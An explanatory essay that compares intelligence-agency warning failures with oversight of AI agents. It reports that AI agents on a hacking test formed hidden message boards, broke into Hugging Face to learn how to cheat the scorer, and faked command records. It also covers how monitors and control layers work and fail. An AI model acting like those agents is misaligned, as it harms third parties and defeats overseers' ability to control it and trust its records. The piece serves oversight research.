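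All seven cases in the table are failures, so the selection can mislead even an investigator who avoids hindsight. To learn how well a sign such as the SIM cards in Gaza predicts an attack, someone would have to count how often it appeared before attacks and how often it appeared when no attack followed.

Dahl's set of failed plots has the opposite bias, as he acknowledges. He cannot tell whether informants were also close to plotters who succeeded, as the FBI's informant in San Diego was before September 11. His count may also understate intercepts, which agencies prefer to keep secret. It may overstate the danger of the plots, too. He cites a Syracuse University research center that examined the cases of people the government had identified as international terrorists in the five years after September 11 and found that only about one in five ended in a conviction.

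Even the number of successes varies by source. Dahl lists 121 unsuccessful plots between September 11 and October 2010, including many overseas. Breslow (2013) reports in *When “Top Secret America” Could Not Connect the Dots* that the Heritage Foundation counted as many as 50 foiled attacks on the United States over a slightly longer period.

Large collections have produced some successes. Monitoring of internet chat rooms reportedly helped uncover a 2006 Beirut-based plot to blow up tunnels between Manhattan and New Jersey. Surveillance under Section 702, which has tens of thousands of targets, led investigators to Najibullah Zazi. The NSA was already watching the courier he emailed, so analysts had a reason to read those messages before most of the others they collected.

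## Whether AI systems can do the reading

An agency using a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to read and write, would not have to be so selective about whose messages to read first. If software transcribed and translated speech ten times as fast as people talk, a hundred copies running day and night would get through the FBI's 2005 backlog of 708,000 hours of audio in about a month.

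AI systems that could do the reading would relieve the shortage of readers, but several of the earlier failures had other causes. A model cannot read a message that nobody intercepted, and a lack of readers was not the problem with V.'s warning, which Israeli officers read and dismissed.

### Translating, sorting, linking and summarizing

In 2001, software could have produced rough English versions of the FBI's unreviewed Arabic material and the NSA's "zero hour" intercept within hours. But the intercept didn't name a target, and a faster translation would not have changed that. Quick translations can also mislead, as when "long movement" in a Gulf of Tonkin intercept was translated as "military operations." A model can list both readings of such a phrase if someone asks. The Japanese naval messages of 1941 were a different problem, because codebreakers had to decrypt them before anyone could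 translate them.

An analyst can sort messages by describing what she wants in ordinary words and having a model score each message against the description. This avoids one weakness of keyword searches. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's 1985 study missed documents that called a train accident an "incident," and a model can usually recognize that the two words refer to the same event. But the results depend as much on the description as on how well the model reads. The two FBI employees in San Diego were mainly looking for intelligence about Anwar al-Aulaqi, and they marked Nidal Hasan's later messages as of no interest. A model with the same instruction could easily have done the same.

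The strongest case for machine reading is that it could link related records. A model that compared whole records, instead of just names and birth dates, might have matched the "Tsarnayev" on the watchlist to a man the FBI had already interviewed, since both entries had the same mother and came from the same area. It could have put all eighteen messages between Hasan and Aulaqi side by side. It could also have connected the 2001 reports that mentioned Khalid Sheikh Mohammed's nickname, Mukhtar.

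Software can link only the records it can open. In 2001 many FBI agents had blocked access to their files, and in 2009 the message connecting Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab to Aulaqi was not in the databases that officials searched. Opening every file to one system would solve this, but it would also remove barriers that agencies put up to protect their sources and Americans' privacy.

A model can also summarize what it has read for a senior decision-maker. Herzi Halevi, Israel's military chief of staff, might have learned of the Jericho Wall plan from a weekly machine-written digest on Gaza, or the digest might have omitted it, as the people who briefed him did. Summaries can also change how certain a report sounds. Over Uruzgan, the screeners reported two children, and the pilot relayed this as "two possible children."

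### What the agencies say they are doing

American officials have described all four uses, mostly in speeches and with few details. David Imbordino, the head of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference in September 2026 that "volume has always been a problem." According to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026), he said the agency was looking at how to "triage so much more" with AI. He expected that analysts would soon use it to compare scattered pieces of information, which can take days or weeks.

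The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in April 2026 that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. No person was involved in writing the report, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026). The projects also included translation and data processing, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The published accounts of Ellis's speech do not explain what the report was about or how anyone checked it.

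Ellis also announced AI "coworkers," which the CIA will build into all its analysis software within two years, according to Semafor. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that they will flag trends for analysts, help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards for sound analysis. Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts," although drafting a key judgment comes close to that. *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that CIA Director John Ratcliffe has said the agency cannot wait for a risk-free approach to new technology because none exists.

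The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite and aerial images, has said the most about how it warns readers that software produced its intelligence. In 2025 its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said the agency labeled products that no person had touched "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, the label shows whether software interpreted the image or handled its distribution, and software also fills in the label. Whitworth wanted commanders and the president to know about the software's role so they could ask more questions. He added that a person may need to double-check the output when it concerns targeting, warning or safe navigation.

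As Whitworth described it, the label shows what the software did, but not how often it misses something. The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, promised in August 2026 that a human would always "double-, triple-check" what models produce. In ExecutiveGov's report, he was discussing compliance with the law, but a lawful summary can still fail to mention an attack.

If people have to check whatever the software flags, how much they can review becomes the limit again. In the earlier example, the readers could just about keep up once the filter's false alarm rate fell to 1 percent. If machine reading encourages that agency to collect a million items a day instead of 100,000, the same filter will flag about 10,000, and the readers will get through a tenth of them. Something similar may have happened with Project Maven, where much of the time saved appears to have gone into striking more targets.

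### How well models do this kind of work

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work, which resembles an analyst's job in some ways. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch scored the results against the standards it sets for employees, and the two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of those standards on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, write that if a human had done work of this quality, it would have been rejected or sent back for changes on every task.

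The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to test other models and set the limit on their output length too low, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about those models' abilities. An intelligence analyst would make the same mistake by concluding that an enemy had gone silent when her own listening station was switched off.

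Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analyzing a data center. If the scores from the two rounds are comparable, the best average rose by 17 points in about a month, so any list of weaknesses may soon be out of date.

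Two of the weaknesses Hong found matter a great deal for intelligence work. The models struggled to pick out the key findings, which is the main purpose of a summary, and they preferred their own output to better human work. The CIA's planned AI coworkers would both draft judgments and check drafts against the agency's standards. If one model does both jobs, it may approve a draft that a good human editor would reject.

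The Center for AI Safety, a research organization, also built an AI judge that opened the finished work of a model and of a human professional and decided whether a client would accept the model's version. The center's paper, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, nevertheless concludes that human judges remain necessary. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was asked to design a bathroom. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, which would have given a client no reason to complain, but its actual 3D model was crude and misshapen.

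Legal document review is closer to what the FBI's readers did in San Diego. In a benchmark by Percipient, a company that sells document review, most models scored well on simple review tasks. Sherman reports in *Frontier AI models struggle with complex legal tasks, benchmarking study finds* that they had more trouble with specialized subjects, struggling to average above 84 out of 100 on insurance coverage and 62 on employment. This suggests that a model may need more help with an obscure militant group than with routine correspondence.

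These tests don't measure how many of a dozen signals a model would find among 100,000 messages. An agency could measure that by running the model on an old archive and counting what it flagged. The 26,581 Japanese naval intercepts from 1941 would be a poor choice, because a model trained on histories of Pearl Harbor could name the target without using the intercepts. The FBI's 7,143 documents from the Aulaqi case would be better if someone first changed the names and details that could identify Hasan. The agency could then compare the model's results with what the two human readers noticed.

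### When one model reads everything

One model may make the same mistake every time, while several human readers will make different ones. Suppose a group planning an attack sends six messages, each read by a different linguist who has a 25 percent chance of missing the signal. If the linguists' mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all six miss it is about 1 in 4,000. Now suppose one model reads the messages of ten such groups. It catches the signal in every message from nine of them but takes the tenth group's code word literally all six times. The model finds 90 percent of the signals, compared with 75 percent for the linguists, but it entirely misses one plot in ten, which is about 400 times the linguists' rate.

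The comparison exaggerates the difference between human and model errors. People who work together share assumptions, and most of the Israeli officers who explained away the signs on October 6 believed that Hamas was deterred. A model's errors also vary somewhat with the wording of a message and its instructions. Repeated errors are easier to fix. Once someone notices that the model misreads a code word, the agency can correct the instructions and run the whole archive again, which no office could do with linguists.

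An enemy can exploit an error that repeats. In *Drowning In Data* (2026), Jared Martin, a former Army intelligence analyst, warns that adversaries may tamper with a model's training data or keep their activity just below the level that it flags. Hamas had to fool many Israeli officers and did not fool V, but a group that found one reliable way past a model could use it for every message.

Omissions in a summary are harder to detect than errors. A reader may notice a wrong meeting date because it conflicts with something else, but if the summary leaves the meeting out, nothing on the page looks wrong. In *ai and expertise*, Martin, writing under a pen name as a counterintelligence analyst, describes intelligence as decision-makers delegating their senses and their sense-making to an agency. When the agency's analysts in turn delegate their reading to a model, they cannot tell what it left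 out, just as a president reading the daily brief cannot tell what his staff left out.

Small losses also add up when a model summarizes other summaries. If it condenses intercepts into reports, reports into desk digests, and digests into a brief, and keeps 95 percent of the important points each time, about 86 percent reach the reader.

Human staff leave things out too, but they usually know what they have read. V. knew what her superiors were ignoring and kept writing to them. If only a model reads a message and it leaves the message out, no one will know to object. Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that software that rewards speed and easy reading can gradually weaken analysts' understanding, and that the damage rarely shows up as an immediate error. Unit 8200's pooled database seems to have had a similar effect.

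### Second models and human checks

One answer is to have several different models read the same material. The agencies are already moving toward using several models for other reasons. Ellis said the CIA wanted several suppliers so that no single company could constrain its use of AI, and Kosiba wants the NSA to have access to a wide range of models.

The gain from a second model depends on how the agency uses it. The table below covers the agency in the worked example, with the same readers and 100,000 items and 12 signals a day. Each model flags 90 percent of signals and 1 percent of noise, and the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

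| Arrangement | Items flagged | Signals found |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1,011 | 8.0 |
| Two models; readers take anything either one flags, in random order | 2,002 | 4.5 |
| Two models; readers start with items both flag | 2,002 | 8.1 |

The second model makes things worse if it is used carelessly, because it doubles the false alarms, and it barely raises the daily total even when used well. It mainly protects against a repeated error. Suppose the first model misses all six messages about a plot and the second flags all six. In the last arrangement, readers get through about half the items that only one model flagged, so they would have about a 94 percent chance of recognizing at least one of the six.

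Two models' mistakes are probably at least partly related, since developers train them on much of the same text. Kim Taipale's proposal for searching in stages had the same difficulty. Epoch's November results are slightly encouraging, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on its general index of benchmarks but 17 points apart on its staff's work. Before relying on one model to catch the other's mistakes, an agency would need to know whether they failed on the same parts of each task, which the averages do not show.

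People can also find common faults by checking a random sample of the model's work. If 2 percent of summaries omit something important, a person who compares 150 of them with the original documents has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such omission. The checker should read the original first, because people tend to trust automated output even when it is wrong, a habit Jared Martin calls automation bias.

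Random checks are much worse at finding rare signals that the model has discarded. In the one-model arrangement, the model discards about 99,000 items a day, including about 1.2 signals. A person who checked 100 of those items each day would find a missed signal about once every 825 days.

Planting test messages is a faster way to measure the hit rate. If an agency plants 100 invented messages and the model flags 90, the true hit rate for messages of that kind is probably between about 84 and 96 percent. But testers can plant only the kinds of messages they have thought of. In the summer of 2001, few testers would have thought to include a report about a student who wanted to learn to fly a Boeing 747.

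## Whether the lessons apply to overseeing an AI-run organization

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by itself, running code, opening files and writing messages. A company can run thousands of agents at once. The people in charge are principals, as a president is, and see only a small part of the work.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents and each writes 2,000 words an hour. Together they would produce two million words an hour. A person reading 250 words a minute can read 15,000 words an hour, so keeping up would take about 133 people reading without pause. Because agents also work at night, covering the whole week would take about 530 people, each reading for 42 hours.

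Real workloads are already too large for people to read. In September 2026 OpenAI reported on a simulation that used more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. Checking the work on each task for ten minutes would take one person 9,000 hours, or about four and a half working years. In July the company had launched tens of thousands of agents on a single cybersecurity test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. METR obtained about 1,300 transcripts, which record what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. Many were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). If the transcripts averaged 1.5 million words, one person would need 100 hours to read each one and about 65 working years to read them all.

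### Why the same failures seem likely

In an AI-run organization, serious misbehavior is probably rare compared with routine work. People can't read any more than they could in 1941, and storing a transcript takes far less effort than reading it. The agency in the earlier worked example faced much the same conditions, and it found fewer signals after it added new sources. AI models can do the first reading, but someone still has to judge what they flag.

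Better-behaved agents may not reduce reviewers' workload. In OpenAI's simulation, its new model GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company ran twice as many tasks, its reviewers would have about as many flags to check as before, and the base rate would be about half as high.

### Powers that a spy agency lacks

An intelligence agency has to work with whatever information an adversary fails to hide. The US Navy could not order Japan's carriers to report their positions. A company can decide, before its AI agents start work, what they will record. It can also require short reports in a fixed form, in which each agent states, for example, whether it went outside its assigned files or concluded that its task was impossible. A simple program could count those answers across 10,000 agents.

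The company can question its agents too. The FBI decided not to interview Nidal Hasan, partly because he might have learned that it was reading Anwar al-Aulaqi's messages. A company has much less reason to hide that it keeps records of its agents' work.

It can also run the same task again under different conditions. After the July test went wrong, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures how often a model attacks systems outside its task. That rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for its products. Nobody can rerun the night of October 6, 2023, with tanks at the Gaza border to find out whether Hamas would have called off its attack.

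Finally, the company can stop its agents and usually lose only some computing and researchers' time, whereas an alert in 1941 would have meant sending a fleet to sea. The company can therefore justify stopping them on a much weaker suspicion.

### The July 2026 break-in

Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 of them used a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal service, and about 700 took part in the attack. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 percent of those involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

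Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete as set. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored, so that they could trick the scoring program into passing them. OpenAI's technical report puts more emphasis on the search for ready-made solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of METR's three investigators, lists both motives and says learning about the scoring was the most common.

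OpenAI's report also sets out what its staff noticed before and after the attack.

| Date | Who noticed, and what | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | None mentioned in OpenAI's report |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the research network; responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
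| July 5 | Monitoring flagged an outage of the shared service; responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, repaired it and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 17 | OpenAI learned that Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | The security tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's systems | Responders investigated and soon stopped the test |
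| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and disclosed the incident publicly the next day |

OpenAI therefore discovered its part in the attack nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim announced it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

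OpenAI had stored the agents' actions and written reasoning, including their plans to cheat, so collection was not the problem. The nearest equivalent before October 7 would have been the minutes of Hamas's military council, which Israel did not have. But OpenAI's automated monitoring of written reasoning had focused on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research tests, so much of this evidence probably went unread until after the agents' attack.

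Unread transcripts are only part of the explanation, because staff had noticed the message board twice by the end of June, and the responders on June 27 knew about it. But according to OpenAI, on July 5 and 6 the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the board or why the agents' communication was significant. Israel's chief of staff had similarly never heard of Jericho Wall. The repairs OpenAI lists for those two days dealt with the service and its credentials but not with the agents' reasons for contacting one another, and on July 8 agents set up another board.

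The report does not give the number of other alerts the responders were handling, so it is hard to judge whether they were overloaded. The problem may instead have been familiarity. A hacking test is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, and people who run such tests get used to seeing it, much as Admiral Bloch had grown used to false reports of submarines.

The misbehavior was also far more common than terrorist plots are among phone calls. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board were 4 percent of them. A random sample of 100 transcripts from the whole period would have had about a 98 percent chance of including at least one from an agent on the board, and machine readers could have checked 100 transcripts every day. A sample taken on the first evening would probably have missed the new board, though, because only about 50 agents had found it within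 the first few hours.

OpenAI could have improved on a random sample by starting with the hardest tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A task the models had never solved was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as one they had solved. OpenAI worked this out afterward, but the test's creators had already warned that some tasks might be impossible.

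### When agents falsify their records

The powers to record, question and replay are much less useful if agents misreport what they did. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of those it studied, in which an agent had made the record show a false result for one of its commands. The true number is probably higher, because METR's software missed some cases. All the fakes METR found were small, obvious experiments. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST."

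OpenAI's report says that no such attempt OpenAI observed had changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. This seems to contradict METR, but both may be right, because the statement comes in a discussion of training and METR studied the July test.

The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they expected to read their transcripts. Greenblatt writes that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In one of the worst cases the investigators found, an agent gave a malicious code change a misleading description. The agents also did not seem interested in disguising their written reasoning, and often stated there what they were trying to fake. An overseer who read that reasoning would have learned about the false records.

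This advantage may not last. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines how well models solve problems without writing out their reasoning (their chain of thought), and how well they can control what they write in it. Improvements to the underlying model tended to make models better at solving problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for success, could increase models' control over their written reasoning, and so could training on text that other models wrote. The researchers call these measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

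An overseer can partly protect itself by keeping separate records that agents cannot alter and comparing them. METR looked for the action that had produced each of 100 random messages from the board, and from this estimated that its transcripts covered well over 95 percent of the relevant activity there. An intelligence agency can seldom check an adversary's papers this way. But by July 19 the agents had gained enough control of OpenAI's systems that METR could not rule out that they had changed or deleted some messages, although it thought this unlikely.

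The investigators also had to rely on AI to read the material. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total and used about $400,000 in computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents analyze it. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and did not always highlight the main findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time.

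GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack. The CIA and the FBI would hesitate to have a suspect's colleague summarize the suspect's mail. METR saw no specific case in which its analysis agents lied, but was not confident that it would have caught one. It found that they tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The first analysis of the misleading code change did not make clear that the agent had acted maliciously.

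### How OpenAI monitors its agents now

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to research tests and training. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers, followed by a human response.

1. Activation probes, which are simple detectors that read a model's internal numerical state as it works.
2. A model that acts as a reviewer.
3. An investigative agent.
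4. An automated investigation.

Oversight in which each layer examines only what the previous one flagged resembles Kim Taipale's staged search, which works best when the stages make unrelated mistakes. Probes have some promise here because they use different evidence from a reviewer model that reads text, so a probe might still flag an agent whose misleading explanation fooled the reviewer. But if the probe misses something, the later layers may never examine it.

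OpenAI also tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic, and has people try to defeat it. Simulated attacks are less reliable than the planted messages an intelligence agency could use, because an agent may behave better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses this problem as "eval-awareness."

OpenAI has changed the rules for responders as well as the software. According to its August report, the monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June 27, when the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it.

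OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI makes it knowing what the attack looked like and gives no false alarm rate. Suppose the company runs 30,000 agents a day and the monitors wrongly page someone about one agent in a thousand. Responders would get 30 false pages a day, or 15 hours of work if each took the full half hour. At one in a hundred, they would get 300 a day and would soon have to choose between pausing a lot of research and dismissing alerts quickly. An alert in July would also have gone to people whose colleagues had already investigated an alert about the message board and let the test continue.

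### Responsibility in teams of agents

Agents can leave a problem to one another, much as the FBI's offices in San Diego and Washington did with Nidal Hasan. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. They could not do both, so they had to choose which goal to favor.

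In the basic team, a manager split the work into eight parts and gave each to a different agent. Teams running on Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model in the study, wrote programs whose hit rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than that of a single agent's programs. For two other models the gap was about 35 points, and for the two least capable it was 5 points or less.

The researchers then tried different ways of organizing the team. The table gives the change in hit rate from the basic team, averaged across all five models.

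| Arrangement | Change in share of sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Group chat | +13 points, which could be chance |
| Manager writes a safety document | +15 points |
| One agent is the safety lead | +26 points |
| Safety document and safety lead | +32 points |
| A single agent does all the work | +24 points |

The safety lead was responsible for the finished program and could change any part of it. Spreading responsibility across agents worked less well, whether by telling every agent that it was personally responsible for safety or by requiring agents to report concerns to the manager. Having agents review one another's work was also unreliable, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

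Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, to notice that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it. Differences in these three behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The model that labeled the behaviors had access to the outcome of each run, so hindsight may have biased its labels. It had to quote evidence from the transcripts, which limits this bias but does not remove it.

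The results were less clear on other tasks. When agents built a news recommender that had to balance gaining page views against limiting misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. The three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. In a third experiment, teams wrote consulting proposals, some for unethical projects such as evading sanctions. Naming an independent ethics lead raised the ethics scores of teams running on an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, above those of a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the study's authors.

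The safety lead mostly made the team more cautious. The team's program caught more sepsis cases by treating more patients and spending more money, so its higher hit rate does not mean it was a better program. An overseer may want that caution, but a company that wants both to catch sepsis and to limit spending would have to decide how much caution to pay for.

The Hasan case is a close parallel in one respect, because the FBI agent in San Diego had no power over the office whose assessment he doubted. An AI agent assigned to one part of the program might likewise see a fault in another part but be unable to fix it. The safety lead had the power to fix such faults. But the Washington office had assigned an officer to Hasan, so assigning someone helps only if that person examines the whole problem.

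The agents in the study were also working toward goals their overseers had set. The agents in the Hugging Face attack had leaders of their own, and more coordination made that group more dangerous. METR estimates that one agent, which was trying to cheat the scoring program, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

### Which lessons carry over

The arithmetic of review capacity is the same whether spies or AI agents produced the records. The lessons about responsibility also apply, because someone still has to own each warning, leaders have to hear about it, and it must be clear who can stop the work. In its August plan, OpenAI promises to define which teams must take part in a response and who may pause or end an activity. The Webster Commission asked the FBI for similar rules after Fort Hood. Fixed assumptions are just as dangerous, particularly where staff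 expect AI agents to behave suspiciously.

Other lessons need changing. Intelligence agencies rank material by source, while an overseer can rank it by the task it assigned. Agencies also hide their sources so that an enemy won't change its behavior. An overseer can tell its agents that it is watching, but it has to be careful about how it uses what it reads. If a company penalizes a model in training whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on written reasoning. The comparison with double agents is also more worrying here, because the same model may do the work and check it.

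Erik Dahl's argument that prevention requires precise warning mostly does not apply to overseeing an AI-run organization. The missing date in Sergeant V.'s warning mattered because an army can't stay on full alert indefinitely. But an overseer who learns that its agents are secretly exchanging messages can pause them without knowing their target or when they plan to act. David Kahn's explanation for Pearl Harbor, that there were no true signals to find, is also a poor excuse for a company that can choose what its agents record.

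Stopping agents requires knowing where they are running. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models behind the attack. Six days later, they found another version still in use.
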